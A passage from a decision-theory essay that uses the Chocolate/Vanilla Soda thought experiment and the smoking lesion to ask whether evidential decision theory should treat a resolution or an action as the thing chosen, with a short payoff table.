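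| Chocolate Soda, but you are free | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Vanilla Soda, but you are free | 10% | $0 | $1,000 |
| Average payment | | $500,400 | $500,600 |

Resolving on vanilla is worth $200 more than resolving on chocolate, because there is a 20% chance that it gets you an extra $1,000. But if you use the earlier subjects' record to compare eating chocolate with eating vanilla, chocolate is still worth $900,000 and vanilla $101,000. EDT's advice therefore depends on whether you treat the resolution or the eating as your choice.

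In this model it makes more sense to choose between resolutions. If you resolved to eat vanilla and then found yourself eating chocolate, you would know that the soda had overridden your resolution and that you were going to get a million dollars. This would be wonderful news, but you couldn't have made it happen by trying.

Pallas could object that the soda might influence the resolution as well. EDT recommends resolving on chocolate if people who do so are even about one fiftieth of a percentage point more likely to have drunk the Chocolate Soda than people who resolve on vanilla. Making the resolution before drinking the soda avoids this problem, but a smoker can't do the equivalent, because she may have had the lesion all her life, and it may have influenced every resolution she has made about smoking.
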